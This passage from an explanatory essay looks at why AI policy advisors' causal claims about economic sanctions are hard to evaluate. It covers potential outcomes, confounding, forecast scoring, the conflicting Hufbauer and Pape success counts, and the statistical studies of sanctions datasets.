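# Evaluating AI policy advisors where the true counterfactual is never observed

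## What does an AI policy advisor claim, and why can no outcome settle it?

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that officials consult about what a policy would cause or which policy to choose. Asked about a dispute with another state, it might answer, "Sanctions would raise the chance that this government concedes from 20% to 35%." Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one government (the sender) places on another (the target), usually to back a demand. Evaluating the advisor means judging how good such answers are. This is hard because the sender will either impose the sanctions or refrain, and nobody will ever see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had it made the other choice.

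The answer combines claims that need different kinds of checking. One is a forecast that, with sanctions in place, this government concedes with probability 35%. One result cannot refute a probability, but anyone can compare a long run of such forecasts with what happened. The claim that matters most to the sender is the causal one, that sanctions would add 15 points to the chance of a concession that might come anyway. A causal effect here is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it, in the same case. Officials will probably also hear a recommendation, although the answer contains none. Two ministers can believe both percentages and still vote differently, because whether 15 points justify sanctions depends on what the concession is worth and on how much harm to exporters, or to the target's civilians, the sender will accept.

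Some government systems only make forecasts. The US Department of State's (2025) inventory of AI uses listed models under development that predict interstate war, mass mobilisation and mass killings from public data. A good forecast of a mass killing helps a ministry decide where to look, but it does not identify what would prevent the killing.

Other uses are closer to advice. Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation foundation Nesta, finds and summarises evidence on what other governments have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 50 British officials, 40 in the health department and the rest in the Cabinet Office, have tried it on live policy questions. It quotes a former adviser to the prime minister who wanted to see quickly that "a specific intervention does work", which is a causal claim. In American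 diplomacy, *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cables and draft strategic recommendations. There are still few public tests of how good such foreign-policy recommendations are. Ministries also do not always know where AI has contributed. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the British Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify the output.

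Developers can check some of what these tools do against an answer key, a set of answers that count as correct. Policy Atlas, for example, sorts documents by how well their type of evidence can support a causal claim, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. According to Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, the best model put 76.7% of documents in the right category, with 90 human-labelled samples as the answer key. No such key exists for the effect of sanctions on a particular government.

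### The missing half

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains why, using a framework he credits to Donald Rubin. Every case has two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if the target would concede under sanctions and 0 if it would not, and define Y(0) the same way for no sanctions. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without sanctions" might mean silence, an offer of aid or a military threat, so the advisor's 20% means little until someone specifies the alternative.

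With two potential outcomes there are four kinds of target.

| Kind of target | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Concedes only under sanctions | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Concedes only if left alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Never concedes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the sender imposes sanctions and the target gives in. We then observe Y(1) = 1, but the target may have conceded because of the sanctions or may have been going to concede anyway. If the target holds out, it might have done so without sanctions too, or the sanctions might have made it defiant. If the sender doesn't impose sanctions, the same kind of ambiguity remains because we don't observe Y(1). An effect of zero is possible whatever the outcome. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies fully to AI systems that answer "what if" questions about the news.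 Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, note that we can only ever observe one factual world, so we can't directly compare a system's answer with the true one.

It is tempting to think that a concession at least counts strongly in the advisor's favour. It counts for less than it seems to. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, a paper on testing rules for online communities, use a formula for the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome that did occur: 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₁ is the chance of the outcome with the cause and p₀ the chance without it. Put in the advisor's own numbers and the result is 1 − 0.20/0.35, or about 43%. So even if both percentages were exactly right, a target that conceded under sanctions would, more likely than not, have conceded anyway. (The formula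 assumes that sanctions never stiffen a government that would otherwise have yielded. If they sometimes do, 43% is a lower bound.)

Holland describes two ways people still learn about causes. One is to assume that the missing outcome equals one they have seen. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. With sanctions, the equivalent is to assume that the target would otherwise have behaved as it did before, or as a similar government without sanctions did. Neither assumption can be tested, and both are doubtful here, because senders tend to act when something has just changed and no two governments are as alike as two laboratory samples. The other way is to estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in one, which raises a different difficulty.

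### Two hundred disputes

In an invented world of 200 disputes, half are easy and half are hard. Targets concede in 60% of easy disputes without sanctions and 70% with them. In hard disputes, they concede 10% of the time without sanctions and 20% with them. Sanctions therefore raise the concession rate by 10 percentage points in both kinds of dispute, but senders use them mostly in hard ones. Of the 100 disputes with sanctions, 20 are easy and 80 are hard, while of the 100 without, 80 are easy and 20 are hard.

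| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 14 of 20 concede (70%) | 48 of 80 concede (60%) |
| Hard disputes | 16 of 80 concede (20%) | 2 of 20 concede (10%) |
| All disputes | 30 of 100 concede (30%) | 50 of 100 concede (50%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will conclude that sanctions lower the concession rate by 20 points. This error is due to confounding, in which a third factor, here the difficulty of the dispute, influences both the choice of policy and the outcome. Holland's identity states that the observed gap equals the true effect plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups without sanctions. Without sanctions, the 100 sanctioned targets would have conceded in 20 cases (12 easy, 8 hard), against 50 in the other group, so −20 = 10 + (20 − 50). Goyal and colleagues give the example of online communities, which may adopt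 stricter rules because they already have more toxic behaviour. A simple comparison would then make strict rules look harmful.

If the analyst had a record of each case's difficulty, they could recover the 10 points by comparing cases of equal difficulty. Real records don't include it, because difficulty depends partly on what each side privately believes about the other's resolve, and a sender may act on intelligence that no dataset contains.

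A related problem is selection, where the cases in which a government uses a policy, or in which someone records it, differ systematically from the rest. The 200 disputes are an example of selection in use. Selection in recording can mislead even when every recorded figure is accurate. For example, senders might threaten 100 governments with sanctions. If 40 give in to the threat and 12 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin, the success rate is 20% in a dataset of imposed sanctions and 52% in one that also includes threats.

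Confounding also means that "forecast" can refer to two different probabilities. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a policy is observed to be in place, for whatever reason. In the invented world, the chance that a target concedes given that it is under sanctions, written P(Y = 1 | sanctions), is 30%. An interventional forecast is the probability of the outcome if someone imposes the policy from outside, with all else at that moment unchanged. If someone picked one of the 200 disputes at random and ordered sanctions, the chance of a concession, written P(Y = 1 | do(sanctions)), would be 45%, halfway between 70% and 20%. Without sanctions, the conditional forecast is 50% and the interventional forecast is 35%.

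The two differ because a government's decision to impose sanctions is a reason to think the dispute is hard, whereas sanctions assigned by lottery would give no such reason. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) illustrates this with the price of coffee. Observing a price of seven dollars is evidence about whatever caused it, and an analyst who applies that evidence to a price fixed by decree will misjudge demand. *Causality* (2018) treats observation and intervention as separate betting problems, in which a person may reasonably accept different odds after seeing an event happen than after a controlled intervention causes it.

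An official deciding whether to impose sanctions needs the interventional forecast, but a system that has learned from history which outcomes tend to follow which policies may well give the conditional one. The two answers can be worded identically.

### What a good score measures

Forecasters have well-tested scoring methods. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. An advisor that gave a 35% chance of the target conceding scores (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42 if the target concedes and 0.35² ≈ 0.12 if it does not.

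A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives a forecaster the best expected score. The Brier score has this property. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write its expected value as (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true probability and f the stated one. If p is 0.30, a forecaster who reports 0.30 expects 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and one who reports 0.50 expects a worse score, 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Calibration is a looser requirement that stated probabilities match frequencies. If an advisor gives 100 events a probability of 30%, about 30 should happen.

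Suppose two advisors forecast the 200 disputes, and neither can tell the easy ones from the hard ones. The first reports the conditional forecasts, 30% for every target under sanctions and 50% for every other target. It is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.23. The second reports the interventional forecasts, 45% with sanctions and 35% without, and so gets the effect of sanctions exactly right. Its average score is worse, at about 0.25. A government that chose the advisor with the better forecasting record would choose the one whose forecasts imply that sanctions backfire.

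That result depends on what the advisors can see. An advisor that could recognise a hard dispute would forecast 70%, 60%, 20% and 10% in the appropriate cells, score 0.19, and get the causal effect right. An advisor can therefore both forecast well and give sound causal advice, but the score alone does not show whether it does both. The score also covers only half of each piece of advice. Once the sender has imposed sanctions, the outcome can be compared only with the 35% forecast for sanctions. The advisor's score would be the same if it had put the chance without sanctions at 5% or 60% instead of 20%.

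### Why a coin toss works for medicines

Medical researchers avoid confounding by assigning the drug at random. Severity of illness then cannot influence who gets it, and the two groups differ only by chance and in the treatment they received. Randomly assigning the 200 disputes would put about 50 easy and 50 hard ones in each group. The expected rates of concession would be 45% and 35%, and subtracting one from the other would give the right answer.

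Holland's solution is hard to apply here because it needs a large population. With 100 disputes in each group, luck alone would typically shift the observed gap by about 7 points, so a true effect of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from no effect. Nobody can recruit more international disputes the way a drug company recruits more patients, and few governments would let theirs be assigned at random. Holland also warns that if effects vary a lot from case to case, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one case of interest. This is a bigger problem for a foreign ministry, which is usually dealing with one government, than for a regulator approving a drug for millions of people.

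Results also come late, which makes even domestic policy hard to evaluate, though there are thousands of cases and one government sets the rules. In 2014 the British Ministry of Justice split up the probation service and put 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts, without a pilot. Gilbert (2026) points out in *How AI can transform policymaking* that reoffending data take two years to arrive and that nobody can attribute them to a particular provider. Sanctions can last much longer than two years, and in that time governments change and wars start for unrelated reasons.

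A randomised trial of sanctions also has to deal with a target government that cares why they were imposed, whereas a tumour responds to a drug regardless of the doctor's reasons for prescribing it. If the government reads sanctions as a sign of resolve, then sanctions it knows were decided by a coin toss are a different and probably weaker treatment, and the trial would measure the wrong thing. Other governments are watching too, so what a sender does in one dispute can change the outcome of the next. In finance, similarly, *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that a signal which predicted returns in past data can fail once traders act on it, because their trades change prices and the beliefs of everyone else in the market.

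Finally, a trial needs an agreed outcome. Gilbert reports that after the probation reform, the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly while the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, so an evaluator could have called the reform a success or a failure by choosing the measure. Sanctions have the same problem on a larger scale. A government imposing them may want a concession, but also to weaken the target's army, warn third countries and satisfy voters at home. Published success rates depend heavily on which of these aims a scholar counts.

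## Why do scholars count the successes of sanctions so differently?

Two counts of the same 115 cases put the success rate of economic sanctions at 34% and at less than 5%. The higher figure comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who began collecting cases in the 1980s at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The lower one comes from the political scientist Robert Pape, who re-examined every case they had called a success. Testing an AI policy advisor on past sanctions requires an answer key, and these two lists are obvious candidates. Pape and Hufbauer's team disagree partly about which cases belong in the count, but mostly about what would have happened without the sanctions.

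### How a case gets its score

Each sanctions episode in the dataset is a recorded case of a sender threatening or imposing sanctions on a target over some demand. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues define sanctions as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations. They leave out ordinary bargaining over trade, tax and banking, but keep Cold War disputes over expropriated property because these often involved a political quarrel as well. They say they have probably missed quarrels between smaller powers that nobody documented in English, and threats that a government made privately and never carried out.

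Each episode gets two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | Policy result | Contribution of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Negative |
| 2 | Unclear but possibly positive | Little or none |
| 3 | Sender's goals partly realised | Substantial |
| 4 | Sender's goals largely or entirely realised | Decisive |

The researchers multiply the two scores and call the episode a success if the product is 9 or more, which requires both scores to be at least 3. If a sender gets everything it wanted (4) but the coders think sanctions did little to bring it about (2), the product is 8 and the episode counts as a failure. If they had scored the contribution 3, the product would be 12 and the episode would count as a success.

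A lot therefore depends on the second column. Hufbauer and colleagues take their judgements largely from earlier scholars of each episode, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves "a good deal of subjective evaluation". Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, is harsher and calls the evidence behind the codings limited, unsystematic and mostly second-hand. The labels are also inconsistent, since the third edition calls a contribution of 3 "substantial" where it sets out the scale and "modest" where it sums up the results.

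The second edition, from 1990, found 40 successes in 115 cases. The published success rate of 34% is 41 out of 120, because five cases, one of them a success, appear twice. The third edition has 174 case studies, which become 204 observations because some cases involve several goals, phases or targets. It counts 70 successes, which is again 34%.

The overall success rate stayed steady between the two editions, but the rates for particular goals changed a lot. In the second edition, attempts to destabilise a government succeeded 52% of the time and demands for modest policy changes 33% of the time. In the third, the figures are 31% for regime change and 51% for modest changes. An official asking which of these goals sanctions achieve more often would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the edition. Some of this change must come from reclassifying cases, since the third edition widened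 the regime-change category to include pressure for democracy, and it has fewer modest cases than the second (43 against 51) despite covering far more episodes.

### Pape's re-examination

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, counts sanctions as successful only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender had threatened or applied sanctions beforehand, and no other explanation for the concession is more credible. He also defines sanctions more narrowly, as attempts to change a government's political behaviour by making its country poorer. This excludes trade disputes, where both sides are bargaining over money, and blockades meant to weaken an army in wartime.

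Applied to the 40 claimed successes, these rules leave five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigeria's blockade of Biafra, which ended when Nigerian troops overran it |
| No meaningful concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, 1973 |
| Trade dispute | 6 | The American quarrel with Chile over the price of copper, 1965 |
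| Indeterminate | 3 | South Africa's pressure on Lesotho, 1982 |
| Success | 5 | The Arab League's pressure on Canada not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, 1979 |

The 18 cases of force are six military defeats, seven in which the target gave way to a military threat, and five coups or assassinations with foreign backing. Five successes in 115 cases is 4.3%. Pape also argues that 30 of the 115 entries should not be in the dataset, which would raise the rate to 5 in 85, or 6%. Most of the gap between his count and the dataset's comes from the cases of force. Definitions account for less of it: Pape notes that putting the trade disputes back would yield at most nine successes, since two of the six failed even as trade disputes.

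His five successes are not firmly established either. He says it is "quite unclear" why South Korea gave up a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s, and he credits sanctions because no rival explanation is well documented. In two other cases, the Soviet release of six British prisoners in 1933 and El Salvador's decision in 1987 to keep three convicted murderers in jail, he sees no evidence that the target wanted to do anything else.

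There is also an asymmetry in the exercise. Pape reopened the successes and not the failures, so his count could only go down. Jentleson thinks wrongly recorded failures are the bigger problem. Sanctions may have done their part while another element of the policy failed, or they may have failed only because the sender used them badly. (The second kind is a claim about how sanctions could have been used, and would not make the sanctions as imposed a success.)

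### Taiwan, India and Suez

In August 1976 the United States held up nuclear fuel and reactor licences for Taiwan, demanding that it stop reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield material for bombs. Early in 1977 Taiwan dismantled a reprocessing facility, and the dataset records a success. According to Pape, Taiwan carried on at a larger, secret plant until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. The 1990 edition mentioned these later events but did not change the score. Pape has the better case if the demand was to stop reprocessing. The example shows that even the actual outcome can take more than a decade to become known.

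In June 1965 the United States replaced its regular food aid to India with shipments approved one request at a time, to make India invest more in agriculture. India did so, and the dataset lists the case as a success. Pape classifies it as a failure because India was already heading that way. Prime Minister Nehru, who had favoured heavy industry, died in May 1964, and two months later the new food minister told his American counterpart that an agricultural programme would go ahead. But the same minister signed an agreement with the Americans in November 1965 promising large increases in investment, and said that American pressure would help him in cabinet. Pape dismisses the remark as flattery, since the minister hid the link between the agreement and the reforms from other Indian politicians. That seems plausible, but the secrecy would also fit a minister who found the pressure useful and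 could not admit it. Pape has good evidence that Indian policy was already changing direction, but weaker evidence that the change would have been as fast or as large without American pressure.

Suez is an even harder case. British and French troops invaded Egypt on 5 November 1956, and the Soviet Union sent an ultimatum that hinted at rocket attacks. On 6 November the United States refused Britain dollar credits for oil, President Eisenhower demanded a ceasefire, and Britain and France agreed. The dataset counts the ceasefire as a success for American economic pressure, but Pape attributes it to the Soviet nuclear threat. He cites a secret telegram of 7 November in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told Eisenhower that he feared a major war and did not mention economic pressure. Pape also shows from Treasury records that Britain lost $85 million of its reserves that week, far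 less than the $280 million that the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, later claimed to have reported to the cabinet.

The Treasury figures seriously weaken the account of a run on the pound. The telegram is weaker evidence, because Eden might not have admitted to the president who was applying the pressure that it had worked. Pape also quotes Eden telling the French prime minister that he could not go on without the United States, which fits either explanation. The answer also depends on whether one scores the ceasefire or the withdrawal. Later in November Washington blocked Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund to speed up the withdrawal, and Britain and France agreed to remove all their forces only in December. Pape sets this aside because the main crisis was over, but the case for sanctions is stronger if the withdrawal is the outcome.

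The dispute over Taiwan is about what the target did under sanctions, or Y(1) in the notation of potential outcomes. More research can settle it, and largely has. The disputes over India and Suez are about Y(0), what the targets would have done without sanctions. New documents can make one answer more plausible, but nobody can observe what India would have done if its food aid had arrived as usual.

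### Contribution and cause

Elliott (1998), in *The Sanctions Glass*, replied that Pape had misread the purpose of the study. She and her co-authors had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, and had not claimed that sanctions caused it. Lesotho illustrates the difference. South Africa, which surrounds Lesotho, slowed Lesotho's trade and sent in commandos to make it expel refugees whom South Africa called guerrillas. Pape thinks either form of pressure would almost certainly have been enough. If so, Lesotho would have given in to the raids without the sanctions, so the causal effect of the sanctions was zero. By the same reasoning, so was the effect of the raids. Yet Lesotho gave in to the two together, and it would be strange to say that neither contributed.

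Elliott's distinction fairly defends the dataset as history, but it makes the dataset less useful for testing an advisor. A minister who asks whether to add sanctions to a military threat wants to know what the sanctions would add. If the target would yield to the threat alone, saying that sanctions "would contribute" does not answer the question. Accepting the distinction also would not close the gap between the two counts, because it bears mainly on the 18 cases of force and the three indeterminate ones. Restoring all 21 would give 26 successes in 115, or 23%. The six trade disputes depend on a definition, and most of the other eight cases depend on whether the target conceded anything that mattered.

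Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, defended his original findings, and the two sides still disagreed. Nine years later, Hufbauer and colleagues were still using as examples three cases that Pape had rejected as successes. They cite the suspension of Dutch aid to Suriname as an example of sanctions making a substantial contribution, though Pape had attributed the outcome to fear of an American invasion and a guerrilla war. They cite the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda as a goal achieved, which Pape had attributed to the Tanzanian army. They also cite Greece's retreat from Bulgaria in 1925 as a success for the League of Nations, but Pape had attributed it to a naval demonstration that the League chose after deciding against sanctions.

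### Whether sanctions work and whether to use them

Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that much of this debate misses what governments need to know. Knowing whether sanctions work doesn't settle whether to use them, because that decision also depends on what they cost and what else the sender could do. Sanctions that work poorly may still be the best option available.

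Suppose, for example, that a concession is worth $100 million to the sender. Sanctions would raise the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points and cost $2 million, for an expected gain of $3 million. War would raise the chance by 60 points and cost $80 million, for an expected loss of $20 million. A government that compared only the chances of success would choose war over sanctions.

Baldwin objects to Pape concluding from a success rate below 5% that sanctions are not a reliable alternative to force. That conclusion requires comparing the two, which Pape had said he would not do. Baldwin cites estimates that states starting wars win between 40% and 72% of the time, but he distrusts them because studies of war rarely define victory or subtract its costs. He also thinks that leaving out trade disputes removes the cases where sanctions are most likely to succeed.

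Baldwin would also count as success the costs that sanctions impose on a target that refuses to comply. Pape answers, in a passage Baldwin quotes, that such costs do "not turn failure into success". It is sensible for an advisor to report compliance and costs separately, since a minister may want to punish a government without expecting it to yield.

Baldwin is right about the decision, but his argument doesn't explain why the counts differ. Pape and Elliott were arguing about the same 40 cases, and in most of them they agreed that there had been a concession but disagreed about what had produced it. Baldwin's approach also doesn't avoid the missing counterfactual. The 5 points in the example are a causal effect, which a success rate doesn't measure, and the comparison with war requires a second effect that is just as hard to observe. Even "doing nothing" needs to be defined. Baldwin points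 out that when the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over the invasion of Afghanistan, it had already agreed to sell 25 million tons in 1980. The alternative to sanctions was to go ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record.

### What the contribution score does to the findings

Researchers have also used the dataset to ask when sanctions succeed, and the scoring affects the answer. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the original data because he thought problems in the earlier analysis significantly affected its policy advice. He used ordered logit, which estimates how each factor shifts the chance of a higher-ranked outcome, so he did not have to reduce every case to success or failure. He also added three hypotheses from other work on sanctions.

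The third edition tested his idea that support from an international organisation strengthens cooperation among the senders, and found no appreciable sign of it in the enlarged data. It also returned to a two-way split between success and failure, partly because the results were easier to interpret. These studies look at which factors go together with success, which is a separate problem from whether statistics can recover the effect of sanctions themselves.

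Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff, whom Hufbauer and colleagues quote, raised a more basic objection. They argued that the contribution of sanctions is what a statistical analysis should estimate, so coders should not build their own estimate of it into the outcome. Most later studies have used the policy result alone. The third edition reports the analysis both ways. When success means the combined score, a modest goal roughly quadruples the odds of success, with the other factors in the model held constant. When success means only that the sender got at least part of what it wanted, a modest goal raises the odds by about a quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

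The advice to keep demands small is among the project's best-known lessons, and in this analysis it depends on the coders' judgments of what sanctions contributed. Those judgments may well be right. But senders seldom combine sanctions with covert or military action when the goal is modest (they did so in 7 of 43 cases), so coders usually see no rival explanation and can easily credit the sanctions. The data cannot show whether sanctions contribute more in such cases or whether coders merely find it easier to say that they did.

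### Grading an advisor against the lists

Suppose that in August 1976 an advisor had put the chance that American pressure on Taiwan would succeed at 80%. If the dataset is the answer key, the outcome is 1 and the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. If Pape's list is the answer key, the outcome is 0 and the same forecast of the same events scores 0.8² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed guess of 50%.

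The problem does not average out over many cases. Suppose one advisor gives each of the 115 episodes a 35% chance of success and another gives each a 4% chance. For simplicity, any episode that Pape did not accept as a success counts here as a non-success.

| Forecast for every case | Brier score on the dataset | Brier score on Pape's list |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 4% | 0.32 | 0.04 |

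Each advisor wins on one list, but neither has shown that it can tell one dispute from another. Their ranking depends entirely on whose judgement the tester adopted.

Choosing the better historian would not fix this, because the outcomes in both lists depend on a judgment about the counterfactual. In the dataset, that judgment is part of the contribution score, and Pape makes it when he asks whether a more credible explanation exists. An AI system graded against either list is graded on whether it agrees with the coders about something nobody observed. It could do well by absorbing their assumptions about force and economic pressure, and a system that understood a case better could lose marks for it. Grading against the lists also requires a firm verdict where an honest advisor might give only a probability that the target would have conceded anyway.

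A tester could drop the contribution score and judge only the policy result, meaning whether the target conceded. Historians can check a forecast of that, with occasional surprises like Taiwan. But this test would leave out whether the sanctions caused the concession, which was the reason for consulting the advisor.

Another option is to keep only the 80 cases on which the two lists agree. Of these, 75 are non-successes and only five are successes, most of which involved small demands. An advisor that always answered "sanctions will fail" would be right in 94% of these cases. The lists disagree on the other 35 cases, which are the ones that could distinguish a discerning advisor from a merely pessimistic one.

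## Can better data and statistics recover the effect of sanctions?

Historians of sanctions have to judge, case by case, what the target would have done if it had not been sanctioned. Statistical researchers try to avoid those judgments by comparing many cases and estimating an average effect. This has worked fairly well for economic damage, such as lost trade, but much less well for political concessions, which are usually what a minister wants to know about.

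### What a success rate can establish on its own

Suppose 34% of sanctioned targets concede. The average effect of sanctions on those targets is 34% minus the share that would have conceded anyway. Nobody observes that share, but it must be between 0% and 100%, so the effect must be between 34 − 100 = −66 and 34 − 0 = +34 percentage points. With Pape's success rate of about 5%, the range is −95 to +5 percentage points.

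The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since around 1990. The analyst first works out what the data imply with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows the range. With no assumptions, the range is always 100 points wide. Another thousand cases would make the 34% more precise but would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing counterfactual, not from a small sample.

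If sanctions never make a target less likely to concede, the share that would have conceded anyway is at most 34%, and the effect lies between 0 and +34 points. With Pape's figure it lies between 0 and +5. (Both published rates count only the successes that coders credited to sanctions, so they are standing in here for a plain rate of concession.)

Another possible assumption is that senders pick the harder disputes, so sanctioned targets, if left alone, would have conceded no more often than the others did. In the invented world of 200 disputes, 30% of sanctioned targets conceded, compared with 50% of the others. Under this assumption, the effect of sanctions is at least 30 − 50 = −20 points. The comparison that misled the analyst is therefore a lower limit, and the true effect of +10 is well above it.

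Ranges like these can rule out some advice. If an advisor's claimed effects average +40 points over a large set of sanctioned cases, and 34% of those targets conceded, the claims are too high on average, whatever would have happened without sanctions. An average of +15 is possible at that concession rate but not at 5%. However, a 34% rate doesn't rule out either an advisor that always claims +1 or one that always claims +30.

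Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption that sanctions never backfire, and that assumption is doubtful. A leader may find it harder to give way once a foreign government has made its demand public and started punishing the country for refusing.

### Threats that never become sanctions

The success rate also depends on whether researchers count from the threat of sanctions or from their imposition. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that datasets of imposed sanctions miss most of the successes. In the standard model, a sender makes a threat and the target either complies or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions. Since sanctions cost both sides money, a target that would rather concede than endure them does better to concede before they are imposed.

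If each side knew the other's resolve and they could split the disputed issue in any proportion, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions. In real disputes, targets bluff about their resolve, some demands are hard to divide, and a government may fear that giving in now will weaken it in the next dispute. Even so, the targets that haven't given in when sanctions begin will tend to be the stubborn ones.

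In the earlier example of 100 threats, the policy of threatening and following through succeeded 52% of the time, while sanctions succeeded in 20% of the 60 cases where they were imposed. The 52% rate is relevant to a minister considering a threat, but it would be far too optimistic for an advisor to quote it to a minister whose threat has already failed. Neither rate is a causal effect. If 20 of the 52 governments that gave in would have changed course anyway, and no threat backfired, the policy produced 32 concessions.

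Threats over security are hard to study because both governments often keep them secret. Only five of the 116 cases in the 1990 dataset by Hufbauer's team ended at the threat stage. Drezner therefore turned to American demands about trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law often requires officials to make threats openly.

| American demand | Significant concessions after a threat alone | Significant concessions after sanctions |
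|---|---|---|
| Open up to trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Respect labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Protect the environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The pattern is the same in all three groups, although the difference for trade alone just misses statistical significance at the 10% level. One objection is that disputes over fishing nets differ from disputes over nuclear weapons. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower the overall success rate without changing the stage at which successes occur. This is reasonable but not certain, because a leader might find it more humiliating to yield to a public threat over territory than to one over fishing nets, and so hold out longer.

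Even these records leave out governments that changed course before anyone threatened them, and senders that made no threats because they expected to fail. Including the first group would raise the apparent success of coercion, and including the second would probably lower it.

### A larger dataset

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the dataset researchers built to study this problem. It has 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. Coders recorded whether the target gave in, without having to score how much the sanctions contributed. In 388 cases the dispute was still going on or the coders couldn't determine how it ended.

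| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, partly or fully | 27% | 37.5% |
| Target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the sender did better than the target | 32% | 44% |

Even without a contribution score, the success rate ranges from 27% to 56%. How unknown outcomes are treated affects the rate about as much as the choice of definition does.

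The data only partly support Drezner's argument. Under the broadest definition of success, there are 576 successes, 262 at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. If every unknown outcome counts as a failure, threats that never led to sanctions succeeded 46% of the time and imposed sanctions 37%. This 9-point gap is much smaller than the 25-point gap in Drezner's data. Drezner also expected most successes to come before sanctions, but slightly more than half came after. Secret threats that worked are presumably still missing from the data. Senders also often impose sanctions without threatening them first. In an earlier version of the dataset, 178 of the 510 analysed cases of imposed sanctions had no recorded threat beforehand, so those targets had no chance to yield before sanctions began.

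Adding cases also does not always add independent evidence. Between 2000 and 2005, 71 of the 186 disputes that were not about trade came from one American campaign, which pressed governments to exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. A statistical model that treats these 71 disputes as independent will produce estimates that look more certain than they are.

### What 262,143 models agree on

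Researchers have used this dataset mostly to ask which sanctions succeed. Their answers often conflict, partly because each study reports only a few of the many possible statistical models. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors from earlier research and ran a model for every combination of one or more of them, which gives 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 models.

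Two factors, severe or major costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution, had a consistent and statistically significant association with success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. For many other factors, the result depended on which other variables were in the model. For example, estimates for the cost to the sender were about half positive and half negative. Results depended most on the choice of model when the researchers looked only at imposed sanctions, as most earlier studies had done. Some associations also reversed between the threat and the imposition of sanctions. Threats that included financial measures were less likely to succeed than other threats, but financial sanctions were more likely to succeed once in force.

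An advisor that learned from this literature could therefore cite a published study for nearly any view on questions such as whether sanctions work better against allies. Bapat and colleagues give a good indication of which associations deserve some trust. But an association that holds across 262,143 models can still be confounded by something that none of the 18 factors measures. For example, the sender's private confidence could be a confounder, since a government that expects to win may be more willing to impose heavy costs.

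A more basic limit is that every case in the dataset involves a threat or a sanction. A regression on these cases can therefore compare costly sanctions with cheap ones, but not sanctions with doing nothing.

Published results may also be a biased sample of all results, since striking findings are easier to publish than null ones. *Prior Political Relations Works*, a master's thesis (Benalcazar Jativa, 2018), tested for this bias in 60 estimates from 18 studies of whether sanctions succeed more often between countries on friendly terms. Of these, 68% were positive and statistically significant. The thesis found publication bias, but a positive association remained after correcting for it. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic association for formal alliances, a narrower measure of friendship. Because the thesis covers only one factor in the success of sanctions, it can't show how much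 publication bias affects estimates of sanctions' overall effect.

### How much trade do sanctions destroy?

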